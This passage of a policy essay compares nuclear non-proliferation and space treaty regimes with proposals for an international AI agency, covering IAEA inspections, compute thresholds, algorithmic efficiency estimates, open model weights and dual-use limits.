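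Robichaud's own explanation is that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it, and that outside pressure affected both sides of the calculation. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies, so a bomb would have added less to their security. Export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made a weapons programme slower, more expensive and riskier. Robichaud thinks the widespread belief that states should not acquire nuclear weapons at all may matter even more. Its influence is also the hardest to test, because a government that finds the bomb shameful will behave the same way as one that has no use for it.

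The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made the most difference between neighbouring countries. A country that would rather not have nuclear weapons may still build them if it suspects that a neighbour is doing so. By accepting inspectors and joining a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, it can show its neighbours that it is not building any. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the first of these zones, which dates from 1967. For allies such as Germany and Japan, American protection is probably the main reason they have not built nuclear weapons. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have inspectors, and perhaps export controls, but not the security guarantees that made it safe for many countries to accept them.

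### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was a member of the NPT and let inspectors into its declared sites while secretly working on a bomb. Routine inspections missed the programme. It came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit special UN teams, which destroyed it. Few states will be as open to inspectors as a defeated one, so the discovery is little evidence that the safeguards of the time worked. In the 1990s the IAEA also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

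The agency and its members responded with the voluntary Additional Protocol of 1997, which improved inspectors' access. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheater would probably still succeed. The NPT also allows its members to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel for peaceful purposes, so a state can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking any rule.

### North Korea's withdrawal

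North Korea shows a different weakness in the nuclear regime, because detection did not stop it from building a bomb. Inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium while the country was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and years of negotiation followed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The NPT does not require a state that leaves to return the technology or material it acquired as a member.

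The Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear tests with sanctions, but these have not stopped the country from building weapons. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more, and that it is speeding up production of that material. The sanctions may still have discouraged other countries from trying to build nuclear weapons, which Robichaud considers their main success.

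Governments no longer agree on what to say about North Korea. At the 2026 review conference, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep a sentence calling on the country to abandon its weapons, but Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Russia objected.

### Iran, where inspectors did their job

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. As Wasil and colleagues recount, IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran made a deal with six powers in 2015. Iran accepted extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. IAEA reports showed that Iran complied at first, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. As the American sanctions tightened, Iran kept fewer and fewer of its commitments.

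In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asks what this means for people who want an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. He thinks it would need access, so that it knows where the largest data centres are and can inspect them, and credibility, so that nearly everyone accepts its findings as expert and neutral. The IAEA has both to a large extent, but Brundage writes that "bombs are still falling" even though no one really doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

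Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI. He expects it to help with dangers that almost every government wants to avoid, such as AI that makes it easy to build biological weapons, because shared checks would reassure each country that its rivals are taking at least basic precautions. But inspectors cannot tell governments what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules or a problem that the rules do not cover.

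Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a state has enriched, but they can't easily find out whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about this in Iran's case. Similarly, an AI company might quietly switch off a safety feature because it slows down an effort to automate AI research. There could also be much less time to react with AI. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond if it broke the agreement. Brundage thinks it's at least possible that a dangerous change in an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows.

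Brundage finds it plausible that the 2015 deal, had it survived, would have prevented the war. If he is right, inspection worked as long as Iran got some benefit under the deal for a good report. Iran had much less reason to keep earning good reports once the United States reimposed sanctions despite them. The Iranian case suggests that the designers of an AI agency should plan how to guarantee the reward for a good inspection report as well as how to punish a bad one.

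The bombing has also made Iran's nuclear material much harder to track. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have been unable to since the strikes. They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about in June 2025. Their first visit to the plant was due on the day the attacks began.

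By November 2026 the IAEA had still not returned to the bombed sites in Iran and had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. At a Board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran told the agency that monitoring could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, and it worried about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn. Both sides have an interest in blaming the other, but other governments may share Iran's worry, because a state that shows inspectors its most important sites may also be helping an attacker target them. A government with a few very large data centres would have the same reason to hesitate before admitting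 inspectors.

### The promise to disarm

The NPT has a much poorer record on disarmament by the nuclear powers than on non-proliferation. The number of warheads fell steeply after the Cold War, from about 57,000 held by the United States and the Soviet Union to an estimated 12,187 worldwide in January 2026. But most of this reduction came from the end of the superpowers' confrontation and from treaties between the two, which had their own inspections. The nuclear powers' promise in the NPT to negotiate, which had no deadline, probably deserves little of the credit.

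The decline in nuclear warheads may now be ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the stockpiles available for military use grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025. SIPRI expects the total number of warheads to start rising as well, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia had halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

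Three months after New START expired, the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the talks broke down over a clause stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the clause, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw there was no consensus. He called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

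The clause on Iran was one of several problems. Wan's *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) argues that blaming the clause hides the draft's shortcomings. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers had already forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, and even of milder requests for transparency. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, although each was meant to be a condition of the others. In late November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

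A failed conference does not suspend the treaty or end inspections, and Chatham House still calls the record on non-proliferation impressive by historical standards. But the next conference is not until 2031, and the states that gave up the bomb are getting less and less in return. The nuclear regime had inspectors and export controls to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and it did this well, but for disarmament it had only a promise. An AI treaty that inspected latecomers and trusted the leading powers to restrain themselves would probably develop the same imbalance.

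### No known nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit has apparently held for almost sixty years, but the treaty has no verification regime (Secure World Foundation, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, 2026). Barentine and Venkatesan, in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (2026), consider it possible that major powers already have nuclear weapons in orbit, though they admit that this is "speculative at best".

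If the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held, that may be because states gave up little by accepting it. By 1967 the superpowers could already hit each other with missiles launched from land and from submarines, so warheads in orbit would have added cost and risk for a modest military gain. The absence of nuclear explosions in space since the early 1960s is a success of another agreement, the 1963 test ban treaty, which followed a very damaging American high-altitude test in 1962.

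The prohibition may soon face a harder test. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage satellites indiscriminately and degrade some orbits for a long time. Secure World Foundation lists reasons why this might now tempt a state, including fear of very large satellite constellations and of missile defences. If states resist that temptation, their restraint will be better evidence that the treaty works than their restraint during the Cold War was.

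### What the space treaty left open

Anti-satellite tests have done lasting harm without breaking the treaty's rule on weapons, which covers only weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own in tests. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from these tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. It also reports that states have used only non-destructive means in actual conflicts, such as the cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The treaty may have little to do with this restraint, since a country that blows up an enemy satellite also endangers its own satellites with the debris.

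States may next put conventional weapons in orbit. In 1974 a Soviet space station test-fired a cannon, which Barentine and Venkatesan call the only space-to-space weapon known to have reached orbit. The United States now plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of its Golden Dome missile defence system. Raju (2026) writes in *Space security governance* that this would be the first time a state has openly deployed weapons there.

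Governments have discussed an arms race in space at the UN every year since the 1980s. Raju explains that they have long disagreed about which weapons to prohibit and how to check compliance. They also disagree about whether to start with a new treaty or with non-binding measures. A new working group spent its whole first session, in April 2025, on procedure and adopted an agenda in July.

States have also mostly refused to add to the Outer Space Treaty's rules on resources. The Moon Agreement took seven years to draft. According to Space Hubs Africa's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, it took five more to get the five ratifications it needed to enter into force in 1984. With so few parties, it has not settled whether companies may own what they extract in space. The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws that allow this, but Sandler notes that some other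 states and legal scholars consider such laws incompatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

Finally, the rules date from a time when only three states had launched satellites. The drafters made states responsible for private operators, but they were not thinking of companies with thousands of satellites each. Some of these companies now matter in wars. Russian troops used SpaceX's Starlink network in Ukraine until the company and the Ukrainian government worked to lock them out. China objects to the role of commercial satellites in other countries' conflicts.

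### Is the space regime obsolete?

Barentine and Venkatesan conclude from such developments that the institutions built for space during the Cold War "no longer effectively serve their intended functions". The treaty has no real way to enforce its terms or settle disputes for good, so it depends on goodwill, which they think is running out. They compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They also argue that the United States, which accounted for more than half of launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, is deferring to its private companies and neglecting its duty to supervise them. They want the law to recognise space as an environment that deserves protection in itself, and they want states to make environmental impact a condition of launch licences.

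Barentine and Venkatesan are astronomers, and they say they are not scholars of war or international relations. Their article is an opinion piece, and it does not show that states follow the Outer Space Treaty less than they used to. Most of the problems it describes, such as crowded orbits and debris, come from things the treaty never regulated in detail. These problems still matter to anyone who wants a short treaty for AI, because a treaty can become less useful every year even if all its members comply. Barentine and Venkatesan do not want to abandon the Outer Space Treaty, which they call "our best option to date".

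The treaty's defenders mostly accept that it has gaps and argue that states can fill them without renegotiating it. Secure World Foundation suggests checking compliance with the ban on nuclear weapons by combining government tracking with commercial sensors, radiation measurements and inspections at launch sites. No single method would be reliable enough, but a state might not launch a forbidden weapon if it expected others to notice. Sandler adds that the space treaties, though vague, remain the only rules that all spacefaring nations consistently observe. That is a good reason to keep them, since renegotiation could easily end with no treaty at all.

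### How quickly did the regimes form and adapt?

Both regimes took years to set up. The nuclear one has also changed repeatedly since then, usually after a shock.

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | NPT, 1968 | 23 years |
| India's nuclear test, 1974 | List of exports that require safeguards, 1974 | Less than a year |
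| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years |
| Exposure of Iran's programme, 2002 | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 13 years |
| First satellite, 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 9 years |

If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is treated as equivalent to the first satellite launch, an AI treaty on the Outer Space Treaty's schedule would open for signature in early 2032. On the NPT's schedule, it would open in 2045. The starting point is arbitrary, but no reasonable alternative makes these periods look short for a technology whose leading companies release new models every few months. Even the six years between the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme and the Additional Protocol is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

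Robichaud argues from the same history that weak early AI rules are no reason to despair, since the nuclear regime also began weak and took three decades, and warnings such as India's test and Iraq's programme, to become stronger. This is a fair point, but the nuclear regime had three decades partly because bombs stayed difficult to make and countries that wanted them needed years to build the plants. AI may not allow that much time, and the warning might itself be the disaster the rules were supposed to prevent.

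The Outer Space Treaty shows that diplomats can work fast when the main powers want an agreement. According to Space Hubs Africa, a UN committee took up the text in 1966 and the General Assembly agreed on it the same year, helped by the 1963 declaration. This supports Harding's argument for signing something short and early. There is less support for her claim that states can add to it later. They added three widely accepted agreements by 1975 but none since. Later rules, such as the UN's 2019 guidelines on keeping space usable, are voluntary, and officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits before following them.

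The difference lies largely in who could make changes. No one amended the NPT after India's test or after Iraq. Instead, a small group of exporting countries wrote the export lists, and the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol for states to adopt one by one. The space treaty has no such body, only a committee that decides by consensus. Sandler therefore proposes a regular conference of the treaty's parties, like the annual climate conferences, which could agree on what its terms mean without a formal amendment. Wasil and colleagues recommend that an AI institution have strong technical experts to follow new developments and propose rules for them. An AI treaty would need both the conference and the experts, because some of its most important provisions, such as the amount of computing that triggers an inspection, could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

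## Can computing power be counted and inspected like uranium?

Inspectors could count AI chips about as reliably as they count fuel assemblies in a power station. Finding out what the chips had computed would be harder. Deciding how many chips are enough to be dangerous would be harder still, because that number falls every year as training methods improve, while the comparable threshold for highly enriched uranium, called a significant quantity, stays at 25 kg of uranium-235.

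### Why chips look easy to control

A company needs data, algorithms and compute to train a frontier model. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and has no mass to measure, but compute comes from physical chips. Baker (2023) and Sastry and colleagues (2024) started from this difference in arguing for governing AI through its hardware. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, doubts that the IAEA's methods would transfer easily to AI, but also considers compute the most tangible of the three.

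AI chips are also expensive, very few firms can make them, and a frontier developer needs them in bulk. Belfield estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 took. Another jump of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. It would also take hundreds of billions of dollars and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Almost no company could pay for this, and doing it in secret seems hard.

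The largest training runs have since grown. Our World in Data, a British research publication, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is the highest estimate for any model and about 47 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which has no figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones. Outsiders can see that companies are building enormous data centres, but they often can't tell how much computing went into a particular model, so a treaty would have to make companies declare it.

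Belfield argues that outsiders can monitor the training of an AI model while it is going on. He compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, since both are long and costly industrial processes. Critics often object that AI is intangible software that nobody can inspect the way the IAEA inspects uranium, but Belfield accepts this only for the finished model.

Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Uranium is the material that goes into a bomb, while chips and centrifuges are machines. A company can use the same chips to train one model in the spring and another in the autumn, or to answer customers' questions all year. Counting chips therefore shows what a company could train, but to learn what it did train, inspectors also need to know how it used them.

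*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its permission, and others rely on rules about the chips themselves. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit (2023) in which an auditor sends small cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, which should make companies more willing to accept the checks.

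*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises verification methods around the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. An AI inspectorate would have to check that a declared data centre did what its owner reported, and that the country had no undeclared ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack concludes that there are workable ways to verify AI agreements. He expects the most severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

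### What inspectors could not detect

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a Chatham House comment, that the IAEA's methods would fail for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials that "produce unique, measurable signatures", whereas AI is mostly software and has no such bottleneck. Afina and Lewis think AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as developers release more of it openly.

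They acknowledge that training can take heavy investment and powerful supercomputers, and training is the stage Belfield wants to control. Their argument is therefore much stronger against controlling finished models than against monitoring frontier training.

Chips give off nothing like radiation, though a large data centre can be detected by the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off. That heat shows only that the chips are running, whereas a swab from an enrichment plant can reveal how highly the operator has enriched the uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors don't need to be as capable as the people they inspect. An inspector can weigh plutonium, for example, without being able to design a bomb. According to the paper, anyone who wants to verify what an AI system can do does need to be as capable as the people they inspect.

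Chips also go missing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, or 75,000 chips at a rough price of $40,000 each. This shows how many chips can disappear under an export ban when nobody keeps accounts of them. Keeping such accounts may still be possible, since no international body has tried.

### A worked example

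Suppose that a treaty requires inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2023 American executive order made companies report their training runs. A chip like the H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and a run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips the developer needs is therefore

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

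If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as a small town, so inspectors should be able to find it. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 270,000 of the same chips.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could get the same result with about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar calculation, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also improve, and provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year.

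Meanwhile, more and more organisations own enough chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres among a growing number of them.

### How fast do training methods improve?

The threefold rate in the example is a common estimate, but it may well be too low. Researchers usually estimate the rate by comparing how much computing it took to produce equally capable models in different years. The best-known such study, by Ho and colleagues (2024), found that the computing needed halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

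*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a gain of about threefold a year from better methods, but works from prices. The price of getting a given level of performance from a model has fallen five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looks only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware.

Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, finds a median of about tenfold a year, but its individual results range from 2 to 400 and it calls its method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold. It comes from MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. It looks only at models that reached some level of ability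 with less computing than any earlier model, then averages the trends at different levels using weights its author chose by judgement.

These rates give very different answers to the question of what inspectors would have to look for:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 14,500 | 7,200 |
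| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 480 | 8 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more". It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. No precise figure exists, but a three- to tenfold fall each year is a reasonable range. Whoever sets a threshold should probably plan for tenfold, since overestimating the rate would only mean that inspectors visit some harmless data centres. At that rate, the number of chips needed falls from 29,000 to 290 within two years, and the electricity they draw falls from that of a small town to that of a large office building.

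But small developers may not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a new model architecture (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both help more in larger training runs. If that pattern continues, improvements that save a frontier company a great deal of computing will do less for a developer with a few hundred chips.

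Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some evidence from small training runs. They combined published model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than in the worked example. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Their tests were easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for the abilities a treaty would cover.

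Scale probably has only a modest effect on how much a single year's algorithmic improvements raise training efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate this. A year's improvements might make training about three times as efficient at the new, larger scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the previous year's scale. The gap could be much wider for a secret project far below the frontier.

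### What METR's analysis adds

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains some of the best evidence so far on recent progress. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

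This doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more computing, and the curve alone does not separate the two causes. The figure therefore can't go into the table above. The new pace also may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, the gains from two years of ordinary research and from a backlog of unused computing power arrived at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

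Even if gw is right, the analysis still suggests that progress can come in bursts. A treaty that lowered its threshold by the same factor every year could therefore be needlessly strict for several years and then suddenly far too loose.

Pachocki also proposes using loss as a shared measure for safety standards, with common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is attractive for a treaty because loss measures the result of training rather than what goes into it, so better methods would not make a limit on loss obsolete, as they do a limit on computing.

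But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan is chief scientist of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. OpenAI's figures support his point. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, although the later model was far more capable. An inspector measuring loss would also need access to the model and a test that treats different companies' models alike, whereas counting chips requires neither.

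### Should the threshold rise or fall?

If a treaty sets a threshold in computing power, somebody has to keep it up to date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, as the European Commission can update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without going back to parliament. The panel would track results on a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than earlier models.

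Belfield expects thresholds to rise, so that they affect only a handful of the largest models. The two proposals differ because they have different purposes. If governments want to examine each new frontier model before anyone knows what it can do, the threshold has to rise, because the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. But they would have to lower it to control a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. A treaty with a single rising threshold would stop covering older dangerous models just as many more people became able to train them.

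Lowering the threshold can work only for so long. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if methods keep improving, governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Counting chips could therefore help for a while, perhaps a long while at the frontier, but unlike the IAEA's accounts, it can't be a permanent arrangement.

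### Which of the IAEA's tools have an AI counterpart?

Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each, both for model development and for compute. The study, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, appears in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. It considers each tool separately, whereas most of this debate treats the IAEA's work as a single model to accept or reject. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

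The study sorts the tools by where the information comes from: the country itself, IAEA inspections, or other sources such as news reports. Krawec then asks how technically complex each tool would be, whether one country could set it up alone, who would want it, and whether it would take a year or decades.

The IAEA's database of public information is the tool with the best prospects. Software updates it twice a day by searching the web for nuclear keywords, collecting news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and labeling each item by country and facility. Analysts, each covering a set of countries, spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the database. A similar database for AI could collect model releases, patents, research papers and data on chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's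 permission.

States can also voluntarily tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add summaries of the computing they used, incidents of misuse and the results of outside audits. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it depends on the companies' willingness.

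Krawec gives the inventory list a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one, although it is the measure closest to the core of nuclear safeguards. A data centre could list its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment much as a nuclear facility lists its material, and send the list confidentially to an inspectorate. Chips would be easier to account for in one respect, because they are separate items and, unlike nuclear material, don't stick to pipes or get lost as powder. The "material unaccounted for" should therefore be zero.

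Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and these are the least useful for inspecting computing power. Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent, because there is nothing in a data centre for a swab to pick up. The instruments that measure how far uranium has been enriched have no counterpart either. The nearest equivalent would be a test of what a model can do, which is much less exact.

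Krawec's ratings are one researcher's untested judgements, but their order is plausible and rather discouraging. A public database is easy to set up but contains only what companies and governments reveal, while the inventory that could show whether chips are missing needs a treaty first. Krawec's most useful recommendation may be to copy the IAEA's practice of comparing its sources, because a false declaration is easier to spot when it is checked against shipping records, public announcements and inspectors' own measurements.

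### Is a training run more like a rocket launch?

Space launches are so conspicuous that other states can check them against the UN's register without inspectors. A register of large data centres could work similarly. The buildings are visible from orbit, and Krawec suggests research into whether satellite and thermal images could show how much energy the data centres use.

A register of training runs would be much weaker than the one for satellites. A data centre that is training a model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions, so other states would have little to check the entries against. Entries as vague as the ones states file for satellites would also leave out what other governments want to know. Training a frontier model is easier to notice than running centrifuges in a basement, but other states would still need some access to the data centre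 to learn what it was being used for.

Rockets also have a fixed threshold. A satellite in low orbit has to travel at nearly 8 km per second, as it did in 1957. Cheaper rockets have led to many more launches, but those launches can still be seen.

### Weights that anyone can copy

The comparison with uranium is weakest after training. When a state gives away 25 kg of uranium-235, it has 25 kg less and the recipient has 25 kg more, so the IAEA can balance its accounts. An inventory of copies of a model's weights could never balance this way, because a company that publishes the weights still has them, and so does everyone who downloads them.

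Nuclear knowledge can spread too, but a bomb design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas published model weights are the finished product. Running them takes chips, but far fewer than training does, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

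*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that government restrictions on open weights could backfire. Most countries can't train frontier models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. For many other countries, downloading a model and adapting it is the only realistic alternative to sending their data to a foreign company.

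If governments take that option away and offer nothing in its place, Gomes expects some people to use AI through informal channels and others to depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, regulators would see less than before. He also points out that a little further training can undo a model's safety training, including that of a closed model if its owner lets customers adapt it. This further training uses far too little computing to reach any threshold.

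Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that office workers ignore bans, but not what a government or a criminal group would do without open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better example. It developed a strong reasoning model, R1, despite American export restrictions and published the weights in January 2025. If one country bans its companies from releasing weights, people can still download another country's models, so the ban may do little except change which models they use.

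An agreement among all the countries able to train frontier models, by contrast, could keep the weights of new and more dangerous models from being available anywhere, though it couldn't recall anything already published. Gomes's argument is also limited to restriction without alternatives. He accepts that governments could observe more of the activity if they combined limits with subsidised access to monitored cloud computing.

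He would prefer to leave weights fairly open and put the safeguards into chips, which could prove to an outside body what kind of work they had done. He would like an institution with a role similar to the IAEA's to oversee this, but recognises that the chips already in use are an obstacle. Chip-level checks could cover large training runs and large commercial services, but not a small model that someone has downloaded to a laptop, because no inspectorate is likely to track such hardware. For open models, the most important check has to come before the developer publishes the weights.

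## Can peaceful use be separated from dangerous use?

An inspector who could account for every AI chip in a country would still not know whether people were using the chips to design medicines or to plan attacks. This matters because Belfield and others want an AI agency to promote the technology as well as police it, as the IAEA does. The NPT allows its members nuclear power but forbids most of them nuclear weapons, which works only if inspectors can tell a power programme from a weapons programme. An AI agency with the same two jobs would need to make a similar distinction, or its efforts to spread the benefits of AI could also spread the dangers.

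### Does nuclear technology have a natural line?

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that there are "hard lines" between the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology but none in AI. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the spent fuel, so a country that does either is expected to explain why. But the same AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a program that writes a company's mass emails can write disinformation just as easily.

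Klyman and Piliero are right about AI but overstate the contrast with nuclear technology when they describe bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium extraction as having no peaceful purpose. France extracts plutonium from the spent fuel of its power stations and puts it back into reactors, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium for power stations also takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb.

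Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. An enrichment plant works by removing the other atoms. To reach 4 per cent, a typical level for a power station, it has to remove about 825 of them. To get from there to 20 per cent it removes another 140, and to get from 20 to 90 per cent only 27 more. The standard formula for enrichment work, which allows for the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste, gives a similar picture:

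| Uranium-235 content | What it is for | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent | Natural uranium, which a few types of reactor can burn | None |
| 4 per cent | Fuel for most power stations | About two-thirds |
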